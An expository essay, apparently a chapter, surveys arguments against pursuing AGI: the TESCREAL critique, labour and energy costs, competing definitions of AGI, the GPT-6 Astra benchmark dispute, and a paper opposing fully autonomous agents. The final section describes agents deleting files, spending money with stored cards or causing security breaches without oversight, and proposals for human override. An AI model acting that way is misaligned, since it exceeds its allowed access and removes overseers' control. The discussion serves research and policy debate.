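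Torres might answer that fear and haste go together in practice, because people who expect somebody to build AGI want to get there before someone worse. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, likewise argues that the threat of apocalypse spurs these movements to develop AGI first. The industry's history supports this fairly well. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic worried about dangerous AI and thought they would handle it more carefully than their rivals. This is the best evidence that the seven movements had an effect, since without their ideas fewer companies might have joined the race. But the founders were acting on a belief about danger and competition, which doesn't show that they wanted to breed a better sort of person.

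*Whose Safety?* also questions who belongs to the "humanity" that AGI would benefit. It draws on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought took one kind of man as the model of the human being, and says that the future these movements imagine leaves out Black people and other marginalised groups. A few companies can promise to benefit everyone while letting nobody else help write the plan. One could test the charge by looking at who would own the systems and who would have a vote on how they were used, which would matter whatever the owners thought of Galton's eugenics.

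### Whether the seven belong together

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh published an early attack on the idea in 2023, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They discussed it again in *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Bungacast that introduces Hughes as executive director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and Sennesh as a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University. They share some of Gebru and Torres's criticisms of the seven philosophies and of the rich people who like them, but say that each philosophy also has a progressive wing, which Gebru and Torres ignore. They argue that condemning all seven discourages people from thinking about the future just when new technologies make it necessary. They also accuse Gebru and Torres of reasoning like conspiracy theorists who blame a cabal of Silicon Valley elites.

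That accusation seems unfair. A conspiracy needs people to coordinate in secret, whereas Gebru and Torres rely mostly on published books, old mailing lists and donations that journalists have reported. Hughes and Sennesh's argument about the progressive wings is stronger. If a socialist can want longer and healthier lives for everybody, at public expense, then a person can adopt transhumanism, and presumably want AGI, without sharing Huxley's politics.

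Brennan's main complaint is that Torres treats people who accept one of the seven beliefs as if they accepted all of them. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI will be to blame for the deaths of those it could have saved. Both are supposed to be TESCREALists. (Andreessen even used the word of himself on his Twitter profile for a while, as Truthdig noted, perhaps as a joke.)

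Brennan grants that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share some assumptions, such as that human minds are nothing special and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Republicans and Democrats would look alike to a medieval peasant in the same way, because both believe in elections. So the acronym can help a newcomer follow the argument between the two men, but it is much less useful for working out what either wants a government to do, which is usually what a critic needs to know.

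The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog made a related objection in *Against TESCREALISM*. Torres had cited the seven ideologies' influence in AI as a reason to group them, and the blogger replied that Democratic politics is influential in AI too. The comparison is somewhat imperfect, because singularitarians, unlike the Democratic Party as such, have a view about building superhuman machines. Still, influence alone is a weak reason to group seven ideologies under one name.

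Brennan also notes that many people who work on AI have never heard of any of these ideologies. Gebru and Torres had already written that the ideologies drive the race even though not everyone who wants to build AGI subscribes to them. Torres added in an online FAQ, at about the time of Brennan's essay, that they had never claimed everyone who identifies with a letter of the acronym is a TESCREAList. Effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare would not count.

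This answers the complaint about membership. A minister's reasons for wanting a motorway explain why it exists, even if the engineers who built it never knew them. But if the theory is about a few dozen founders and funders, it needs evidence about what those people decided, and remarks by other members of their movements count for less. The goal has also spread well beyond those founders and funders. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, says it wants to build AGI too. The seven movements may therefore explain how the race began better than why so many companies are still in it.

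Brennan also defends longtermists on substance, arguing that morally repugnant thought experiments are common in academic philosophy and that Torres gives little evidence that anybody has acted on the worst of them. Brennan adds that large funders in the movement typically split their money between people alive now and people in the future. Brennan thinks the real dispute is about facts, since whether people worry more about AI or climate change will depend on whether they expect AI to cause extinction within 30 years.

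This is right for people who think the danger is large, because they can conclude that it is an emergency without counting a single digital person. It is less right when the probability is tiny, because that conclusion then depends on whether trillions of unborn people count. So Brennan can defend most people who worry about AI without defending longtermism.

In the essay, Brennan also attacks Torres's own vision of the future. Torres has called for people to slow or halt technological innovation, and Brennan asks what would then happen to premature babies who depend on ventilators. That is a good question for Torres, but it doesn't apply to the paper with Gebru, which recommends that engineers build systems with a defined purpose, and a ventilator has one.

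### Who gains from the promise of AGI

*The TESCREAL Bundle* leaves some room for a more ordinary explanation, which is financial interest. A billionaire may sincerely believe in the Singularity and also own shares in a company that profits when other people believe in it. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, an article on what it calls "up wing" thought, describes the belief that technology offers a way out of political and ethical disputes because more intelligence would solve every other problem. That belief suits anyone who wants to avoid those disputes. Jaiswal responds that hunger and climate change do not persist simply for lack of intelligence. For example, an intelligent machine might well design a better battery, but it could not make a government pay for it.

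Bender and Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025), a book for general readers, that talk of AGI is largely salesmanship. They think that "boosters", who promise abundance, and "doomers", who warn of extinction, both help to sell the technology by exaggerating its power. They advise readers to ask what task a product automates, how it has been evaluated and who benefits. AI Now's report *Artificial Power* (2025) calls AGI "the argument to end all arguments". It argues that companies use the prospect of AGI, and of China building it first, to defend their demands for data, energy and public support and to present regulation as an obstacle.

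The reasoning is much like Bostrom's arithmetic. If the promised benefit is big enough, even a small chance of bringing it forward outweighs any ordinary expense or loss, such as a power station or a novelist's copyright. Nobody has to show how likely the benefit is, and as long as AGI has no agreed definition, nobody can easily say that the promise has failed.

Companies and their allies argue this way. In October 2024 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told a conference that the world was going to miss its climate goals anyway, and that he would rather bet on AI to solve the problem than hold AI back. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI wrote that American companies were approaching AGI while China was determined to overtake them. It also asked for relief from state AI laws and for the freedom to train its models on copyrighted work. *Deep Hype in Artificial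 General Intelligence* (Belsunces, 2025) examines the public language around AGI as a kind of hype that affects how societies govern AI. Its sources include Altman's blog posts and the transcript of a Senate hearing.

It is harder to show that the promise has weakened regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop American states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Some supporters said the country needed the measure to keep ahead of China. Supporters also argued that without it a company would have to obey up to fifty different sets of rules, which is a concern unrelated to AGI. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure.

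The argument from interests has a limit similar to that of the argument from eugenics. A drug company profits from saying that its vaccine works, but the claim is sometimes true. Likewise, the companies' interest in AGI is a good reason to demand evidence from people with no stake in it, but it isn't evidence that AGI is impossible or far away. Bender and Hanna tend to conflate the two, and since *The AI Con* came out, AI systems have become much better at mathematics and programming than its readers would have expected.

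### What data workers earn

One of the two main subjects of Gebru's institute is the people behind AI systems, according to Time's profile of her. Its researchers study the industry's reliance on badly paid, insecure workers, many of them in poorer countries. Gebru told the magazine that many people want to imagine a sentient machine with no humans involved, and that this is "part of a concerted effort to hide what's going on".

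Billy Perrigo documented the best-known case in the same magazine in January 2023. OpenAI needed labelled examples of violent and sexual text to train a program that would keep such text out of ChatGPT. It hired Sama, an outsourcing company, whose employees in Kenya read and labelled the passages. Some described child abuse, murder or torture in detail. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. OpenAI's contracts paid Sama $12.50 an hour, although Sama said this also had to cover its buildings, managers and other costs. Workers said they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the figure at 70. All four employees Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally.

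The case supports the claim that companies make impressive products partly out of work that users never see, but it only partly supports the argument against AGI. A company with no interest in AGI would need the same filter for an ordinary chatbot, and Sama's employees in Kenya also removed violent posts and videos for Facebook, work unrelated to AGI. OpenAI could have paid the workers more and given them proper psychological care without changing its goals.

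But generality made the job bigger. A developer who trains a model on much of the internet, for anyone to use on any subject, has to guard against nearly every kind of harmful text people write there. A developer building a program to summarise planning applications can train it mostly on those applications, which seldom contain traumatic material.

### The cost of AGI and the cost of AI

Electricity figures need the same care, because data centres do much that has nothing to do with AGI. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or roughly 1.5 per cent of all electricity. It expected them to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, slightly more than Japan uses now. These totals include storing photographs, streaming films and running banks' computer systems. The agency attributed nearly half of the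 expected growth to servers with the specialised chips that most AI systems use. Many of those servers will do work such as recommending videos and answering customers' questions, and their owners would want them even if no one were trying to build AGI.

If a company gave up on AGI tomorrow but kept selling its existing products, it would still need data workers and still use electricity to answer chatbot questions. It would no longer pay to train ever larger models or to build data centres for models that don't exist yet. By this test, the labour costs come mostly from AI products in general, while a large share of new investment comes from the race to build AGI.

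The test isn't perfect, because the products themselves reflect the goal. In *Power Hungry Processing* (2024), Alexandra Sasha Luccioni, Yacine Jernite and Emma Strubell found that multi-purpose models that generate text or pictures used far more energy than models built for a single task, sometimes by orders of magnitude, even on the same task. Much of the electricity that a general chatbot uses to decide whether a film review is favourable is therefore due to its generality. Whether it is also due to the pursuit of AGI depends on why the company chose to sell a general system. It may have done so simply because customers like having one program for everything.

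Companies occasionally name AGI as a purpose of their spending. When OpenAI and its partners announced the Stargate project in January 2025, they said they intended to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years and looked forward to developing AI, "and in particular AGI", for the benefit of humanity. The $500 billion was a planned figure, and a good part of the data centres' capacity will serve ChatGPT users. DAIR's page on the paper cites a much larger figure, the $7 trillion that Altman supposedly wanted, which comes from 2024 press reports about a proposal to expand chip production. Nobody has raised anything close to that amount, so it is better evidence of ambition than of cost.

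The public also pays for some of this through tax exemptions for data centres. Good Jobs First, an American group that tracks subsidies to companies, estimated in 2025 that at least ten states were each losing more than $100 million a year in revenue from these exemptions. Many states passed them years before ChatGPT to attract ordinary cloud computing. The race to AGI has made them much more expensive, but a legislature could repeal them without taking a position on AGI.

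The argument from interests may be strongest on the question of power. Few organisations can spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a goal that might never make money, so a race to build the largest general system leaves out universities, most governments and nearly every small company. Narrow systems seldom have this effect, because a hospital or a translators' cooperative can afford to build or commission one. A company that succeeded in building a general system could sell it in every industry at once, and its rivals would have to rent it or spend as much themselves. Cheaper models that anyone can download weaken this argument somewhat, but the companies that release them still decide what goes into them and when to stop releasing them.

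These objections would mostly not apply to a publicly owned laboratory that paid its data workers properly, used spare renewable power and shared what it made. But Gebru would still ask what the laboratory was building and how anyone could test it.

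## 2024–2026: The case against AGI as a research goal

Even a publicly owned laboratory would have to decide what counts as AGI before trying to build it. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that nobody can decide this on technical grounds alone, because every definition depends on a view of what is worth building.

They start from the idea that intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Health and well-being are other examples. Someone who calls a child intelligent is describing what she can do and also approving of it. Two teachers could agree on everything she can do and still disagree about how intelligent she is, because one cares more about algebra and the other about how she settles a quarrel between friends.

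People who define AGI have to make many such choices. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed that a machine should be able to go into an average American home and make coffee. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework from Google DeepMind, leaves out physical tasks. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested testing whether a machine can turn $100,000 into $1 million over several months. The test a researcher accepts gives them a reason to work on particular skills, such as using robot hands for Wozniak's or running a business for Suleyman's.

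Many definitions also treat intelligence purely as skill at reaching goals, so a machine that filled the world with paperclips could count as extremely intelligent. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that one could instead expect an intelligent machine to judge whether a goal is worth pursuing and to object if it isn't. Such a machine would be a very different product, which companies might be less keen to sell.

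Even if a definition of AGI is only a convention, like the length of a metre, one definition may not suit every purpose. DeepMind's researchers initially treated theirs more or less as a convention, saying they wanted a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. But someone who measures progress wants an average over many abilities, whereas someone who assesses risk may care about a single ability, such as designing a pathogen, and hardly at all about the average. The researchers also rejected Suleyman's test partly because a machine built to pass it might be dangerous. This is a sensible concern about what people should build, but it has little to do with what intelligence is.

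*Unsocial Intelligence* objects when people present the choice of values in a definition of AGI as a technical one, and when a few large companies make that choice for everybody. It does not regard values in a definition as a flaw, and it is not really an argument against AGI.

### Six traps

A year later, all three joined thirteen other researchers to argue that the field should give up AGI as its main goal. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six "traps" that make it harder to choose good goals. They think these traps exist throughout AI research and that talk of AGI makes each of them worse.

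The *illusion of consensus* arises when people use the same word and assume they share a goal. A minister who hears that a company is close to AGI may picture a robot doctor, while the company means software that can do most office work, and neither notices the disagreement. People also disagree about privacy and fairness, but researchers in those fields know this and have learned much from arguing over which kind of fairness they want. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit *Levels of AGI* with avoiding the illusion because its designers discussed the disagreements openly.

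Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that vague goals lead to claims nobody can refute, a problem they call "supercharging bad science". In 2022, for example, one group of researchers reported that their model could link specific objects to a wider visual context, and took this as evidence of "imagination". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that researchers use such words without considering whether the model's ability matches the human one.

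A vague goal also makes it easier to present exploratory results as confirmation. Suppose a team makes 20 separate, useless changes to a model, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing the team's test by luck. The chance that at least one will look like an improvement is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. If the team had said beforehand which change it expected to help, readers could discount a lucky result from any other. If it had promised only progress towards AGI, it could present whichever change passed as the progress it had promised.

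*Presuming value-neutrality* means treating a choice about values as purely technical. One example is "universal intelligence", which Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 as a measure of how well an agent achieves goals across many environments. The agent's score is

Υ = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ),

where the sum runs over environments μ, V(μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes it. The formula looks neutral. But an environment gets twice the weight if its description is one binary digit shorter, so simple games count for a lot and family life for practically nothing. This is convenient mathematically, but Legg and Hutter chose the weights, and someone with other priorities could choose different ones.

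A *goal lottery* occurs when luck or incentives, more than merit, decide what researchers pursue. The name recalls Sara Hooker's "hardware lottery", her argument that neural networks took off in the 2010s partly because chips good at parallel processing happened to be available. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite OpenAI's emphasis on economically valuable work and the pursuit of top benchmark scores as goals favoured more by incentives than by merit. They also note that researchers neglected neural networks for decades while industry invested in expert systems, which follow hand-written rules. That example shows that a field can bet on the wrong idea, but the neglected idea underlies today's race to AGI, and it survived because a few people kept working on it when most of their colleagues thought it hopeless.

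*Generality debt* is similar to technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that somebody will have to repair later. A developer takes on generality debt by calling a system general and putting off deciding what it is for. A hospital that buys a general assistant has to work out for itself which patients, languages and decisions the assistant can handle. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight things that researchers have meant by generality, including the variety of tasks a system can do, the kinds of data it accepts, and whether it can do tasks that were not in its training data. A system may have one kind of generality and lack another. For example, a chatbot might answer questions on every school subject but be unable to learn a new card game.

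*Normalized exclusion* means that the people who set the goals routinely leave out communities and experts whom the results will affect. In 2015 image-recognition software labelled Black people as gorillas, and such errors were still occurring more than eight years later. A company that promises a machine with expertise in everything may see little need to consult experts in other fields. High computing costs also leave universities with little say.

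The gorilla case is a poor example of the effects of talking about AGI, though, because that software had a narrow job. Much of the paper has the same weakness. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues show convincingly that AI research suffers from vague claims, benchmark-chasing and exclusion. But these problems are older than the current enthusiasm for AGI, and the paper doesn't compare, say, groups that aim for AGI with groups that don't. The argument works best for generality debt, since a goal with "general" in its name more or less encourages it.

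### What they recommend

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to state highly specific goals, to pursue many goals by many routes, and to let more communities and disciplines help choose the goals. A specific goal might be to halve the share of breast tumours that rural clinics miss without raising the number of false alarms. Anyone can check whether a system has met it, and patients can say whether it was the right goal. Pursuing many goals would also spread computing power over several approaches instead of putting most of it into AGI.

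They admit they can't rule out that someone will define AGI well enough to keep it as the goal, but they still prefer to drop it. They argue that people often like AGI because it gives the whole field a single goal, which conflicts with having many. They also think the words "intelligence" and "general" will attract hype however carefully anyone defines them. For researchers who do want one overarching goal, they propose "the support and benefit of human beings".

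That proposal is odd because it is vaguer than nearly any definition of AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that there are established ways to find out whether a technology meets the needs of patients, consumers or scholars. Those methods exist, but they work only after somebody has specified which people and which needs, and someone who wants to keep AGI as a goal can make its definition specific in the same way.

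### Attempts at a definition

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", but "most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, says in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, regulation and what societies choose to reward. If a country started paying people to look after their own parents, the threshold for AGI would move without any change in the machines.

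*Levels of AGI* replaces the single threshold with a grid that rates systems by how general they are and how well they perform compared with people. Performance has six levels, from Level 0 (no AI) to Level 5 (outperforms everyone), according to the summary in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024). The chess computer Deep Blue is at Level 4 among narrow systems, meaning it is at least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults. No general system had reached that level when DeepMind's researchers drew up the grid. The grid is an improvement on the charter because two people can disagree about a system's level without disagreeing about what AGI means, though they still have to agree on which tasks to test.

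*A Definition of AGI* (2025) has 33 authors, who are listed in full in the references of *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025). Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety is the first author, and the others include Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and Gary Marcus. Bengio and Tegmark are very worried about AGI, and people who want to prevent it also need to be able to recognise it.

They define an AGI as having at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. To test for this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from patterns in people's test results. The theory has general intelligence at the top, then broad abilities such as reasoning and short-term memory, then more than 80 narrow ones. They score a system from 0 to 100 per cent across ten domains, and 100 per cent means AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*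 (2026) reports that researchers who applied the approach in studies from 2024 and 2025 found "jagged" results, with a lot of knowledge but serious deficits in abilities such as storing long-term memories.

That paper grades competing definitions of AGI. It rates this one highly because psychologists have a century of experience building such tests and because "a well-educated adult" is a fairly precise standard. It also points out that somebody had to decide how to adapt the tests to machines and how much each should count. If the ten domains count equally, for example, a system with no long-term memory can still score 90 per cent. Somebody also had to decide what to leave out. The ten domains are all digital, whereas the list of broad human abilities in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) has sixteen entries, including smell, touch and movement.

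*Unsocial Intelligence* contains an older objection, that the statistics behind general intelligence are consistent with a single underlying cause but don't rule out other explanations. This is less of a problem for a definition that scores each domain separately than it would be for a claim that a high total score reveals a single quantity inside the machine.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, emphasizes learning over existing knowledge. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it says a system would count as AGI if it could learn every skill that people can, "as efficiently as a human can".

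OpenAI and Microsoft needed a legal definition of AGI because a lot of money depended on when it arrived. In 2019 OpenAI had said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Willison (2026) traces how the arrangement changed in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. A 2023 agreement reportedly said OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) said its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

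The $100 billion test is the most precise of these definitions and probably the worst, since an oil company can make that much in a good year. The test made some sense in a contract, because investors cared about the money, but it would be useless for deciding whether a machine can think or whether anyone should build it.

### Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Part of his evidence was Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games in which players have to work out the rules and the aim without instructions. People can solve all of the games. According to ARC Prize, Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent.

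The difference came from the harness, the software around a model that controls what it can use and what it retains between requests. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries over only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for Astra to keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7 per cent at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

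Either number can be defended. A person playing a game remembers what she was thinking a moment ago, so it seems harsh to make a model start each turn with only its notes. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also reports that any developer can use the features in the adapter. But the Standard harness is the fair way to compare models, and Astra's predecessor scored 7.8 per cent on it. Many reports, including The Next Web's own, had compared that figure with Astra's 99.9. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. Using a harness Nvidia has since built, another company's model, Claude Opus 5, went from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level. So it is hard to say whether the possible AGI is the model or the model plus its software.

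"As efficiently as a human can" is also ambiguous, because efficiency can be measured in actions, money or training text. With the adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. But the runs cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 a game before bonuses. Astra also does much less well if one counts the text it needed before it saw a game. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a truly intelligent system should not need to devour the entire internet.

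The table gives the verdict on Astra under each definition.

| Definition | What Astra would have to do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | None possible on the published evidence |
| *Levels of AGI* | Match a stated percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks | AGI at some level, but nobody can say which from these tests |
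| *A Definition of AGI* | Score 100% over ten domains | None possible from ARC-AGI-3 |
| ARC Prize | Learn any human skill as efficiently as people do | Not AGI on the evidence so far, according to ARC Prize |
| OpenAI–Microsoft agreement of 2023 | Be able to generate about $100 billion in profits | None possible, and no longer needed |

OpenAI could have done more to settle the first of these. It has its own test of economically valuable work, GDPval, but left it out of the launch materials, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Even a high score would not have covered roofing and other manual trades. On *Levels of AGI*, the answer is partly yes almost by default, because the paper had already classed ChatGPT as "emerging" AGI in 2023. For the ten domains, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, which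 appeared in November 2026, still used the scores from the 2025 paper.

Opinions about Astra therefore differed. Brockman said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide for themselves, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). When reporters asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that "AGI has arrived", but TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* pointed out that he had recently described the term as effectively meaningless and that his post also promoted Nvidia's chips.

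ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. It had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it can't fairly be accused of changing the rules afterwards. The benchmark's games have fixed mechanics and clear endings, which much of life lacks. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI Institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra can't. Johnson thought nobody could say whether Astra was AGI because there was no stable definition to judge by.

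Marcus complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* replied that Marcus had helped write a definition and then judged Astra by ten other requirements, some of which sounded more like superintelligence. That criticism seems fair, but it doesn't show that Astra would meet the definition he helped write.

The Chinese site Huxiu concluded instead, in *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), that if Astra had really reached AGI, people would have stopped arguing. But Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Agüera y Arcas and Goertzel mean different things by AGI, and would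 probably still disagree about a system much more capable than Astra.

### Whether to abandon the goal or specify it

Disagreement over how to define a goal isn't enough to disqualify it. Medical researchers have never agreed on what health is, including whether it covers happiness and whether deafness is an illness or a way of life, but they have still developed vaccines. *Unsocial Intelligence* itself puts health in the same class of concepts as intelligence.

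Health has some advantages as a goal. Nearly everyone wants it, and patients usually notice when a treatment makes them worse. Researchers also seldom try to increase health directly. They try to lower blood pressure or keep more people alive five years after a cancer diagnosis, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend similarly specific goals for AI. The comparison therefore supports keeping AGI as a vague background goal, if researchers work toward more specific ones, more than it supports trying to build a single machine that counts as AGI.

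A vague goal can also encourage people to pursue unpopular research. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s, when money and enthusiasm for AI were scarce, researchers who talked about building real thinking machines risked looking like "a nutcase". He and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on the subject in 2002 when Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence" for the title. The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997, but hardly anybody had noticed. The name gave a small group a reason to keep working on a question that most of the field had set aside. The vague term was useful then, but this is a weaker defence of it now that companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

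Those who still want AGI mostly answer the complaint that the term is vague by trying to define it more precisely. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from researchers at Google, proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. They say that without a sound way to measure progress, researchers can't communicate it well and policymakers can't write effective rules. They also say AGI could speed up scientific discovery, raise productivity and help with some of humanity's most pressing problems.

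OpenAI has moved towards another measure. On 30 November 2026 it published an essay arguing for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The company suggested that thresholds could depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). If a model gives the word that actually comes next a probability p_i at each of N places in a text, its perplexity is

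exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p_i).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts words, and a lower figure is better. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. Anyone with access to the probabilities can calculate perplexity, but there is no comparable way to calculate whether a system is "generally smarter than humans".

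But OpenAI also calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ, which should make critics suspicious. Perplexity depends on the test text, and a model might predict American news very well and Swahili poetry badly. It also doesn't measure whether a model would help someone make a weapon. OpenAI does at least propose using it with other evaluations. This approach seems better than arguing about whether the company has reached AGI, because a regulator could in principle enforce a limit, but somebody would still have to decide how low a perplexity is too low and why.

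Vagueness alone seems like a reason to specify the goal, but once people specify AGI, it tends to turn into several goals. A hospital that wants accurate diagnoses has little reason to care whether the same system is also above the 90th percentile at writing sonnets. Combined performance across tasks matters only to someone who wants one system that can do everything, and that person needs to explain why they want it.

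One good explanation would be that general systems are better even at particular jobs. Agüera y Arcas argues that a model can't predict text well without learning a great deal about the world. If he is right, a developer who wants a good mathematical assistant may do best to train it on nearly everything and then improve its mathematics. Astra fits this explanation fairly well. Axios reports that it both helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers and set records on tests in biology, chemistry, medicine and physics. High test scores are not cures, but a system that helps in several sciences could be very valuable, especially for problems that span more than one. OpenAI's essay cites gains in science and medicine as reasons to keep building smarter AI, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

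Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say very little about these benefits, which is the largest gap in their argument. They could answer with AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and earned two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold does one narrow task, and biologists can check its predictions. But DeepMind built it, and DeepMind's stated long-term aim is AGI. Nobody can test whether that aim attracted the people and money that made AlphaFold possible, or whether those people would have done as well or better at an institute for biology.

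A sharper definition of AGI would not answer the rest of their objection either. If every company agreed that AGI meant scoring 100 per cent on ten tests, the illusion of consensus would be gone, but the companies might concentrate on those tests even more than they do now, and the people left out of choosing them would still be left out. Their case for many goals therefore depends less on the vagueness of AGI than on how much one goal crowds out the others. That depends partly on budgets, which their paper doesn't try to measure.

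Dropping the term AGI would probably not change those budgets much. By September 2026 Sam Altman was calling it an "irrelevant marketing term", and OpenAI had already removed the term from its arrangement with Microsoft. But in December he told a conference that the company's next class of models would be the smartest known thing in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).

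## 2025: The case against fully autonomous agents

A company could drop the word AGI and still sell software that acts without asking anyone. In February 2025, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh, Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli, who all worked at Hugging Face, opposed the most autonomous form of such software in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They argued that risk grows with autonomy, and they found no clear benefit in giving an agent complete control. Their case doesn't depend on what intelligence is or on whether language models understand anything.

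### What Mitchell and colleagues would prohibit

They define an agent as software that makes plans to suit unpredictable surroundings. This includes a program that books a flight and looks for another when the first sells out. They also collected more than 20 other definitions from textbooks and company websites and found that most require the software to take at least one step without a person's input.

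They then consider how agents might help or harm each of fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy and fairness, and whether the risk grows with autonomy. They think it does for safety. Steps that look harmless one at a time can combine into something harmful, and an agent that uses a computer through the same screen as a person can delete files or spend money with a stored card without setting off any alarm. The security risk also grows, because an agent that writes its own code might cause a breach its developers never foresaw. At the first four of the paper's five levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders.

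Greater autonomy could help or harm other values. A more autonomous agent may save time, or it may make mistakes that take longer to fix than the original job would have taken. Some risks, such as biased output, come largely from the underlying model and are present at every level of autonomy.

The argument is weaker in the appendix, which describes each value at each level. The entries are judgements unsupported by measurements, and at the top level they present the worst case as normal. Under accuracy, for example, the appendix describes a fully autonomous agent as acting on fictional scenarios "without possibility of verification or correction". But someone else can usually read the code an agent has written or check what it did. The appendix also lists benefits at the top level, such as the complete automation of complex processes and possible breakthroughs on climate. These may not be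 worth the risk, but they are hard to reconcile with the conclusion that there is no clear benefit.

Mitchell and colleagues cite a false alarm from 1980, when American computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people discovered the mistake by comparing the alarm with other warning systems. The incident is a good argument for keeping people between an alarm and a launch, but it has little to do with software that writes code, since a very simple program connected to the missiles and set to fire when the alarm went off would have been enough to start a war.

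The prohibition covers only the highest level of autonomy, so an agent could still choose its own steps as long as people had decided beforehand which tools it could use. Mitchell and her co-authors don't rule out AGI either, but they write that people should always keep some control over it if anyone builds it. They ask developers to adopt clear levels of autonomy, build reliable ways for people to override an agent, and find methods of checking that it stays within its limits. Mitchell similarly says in the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Coming Age of Agentic AI* that innovation is most needed in guardrails, security and the handling of privacy breaches.

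### One refund at five levels

Engineers have ranked automation in this way for decades, and driverless cars have their own scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely.

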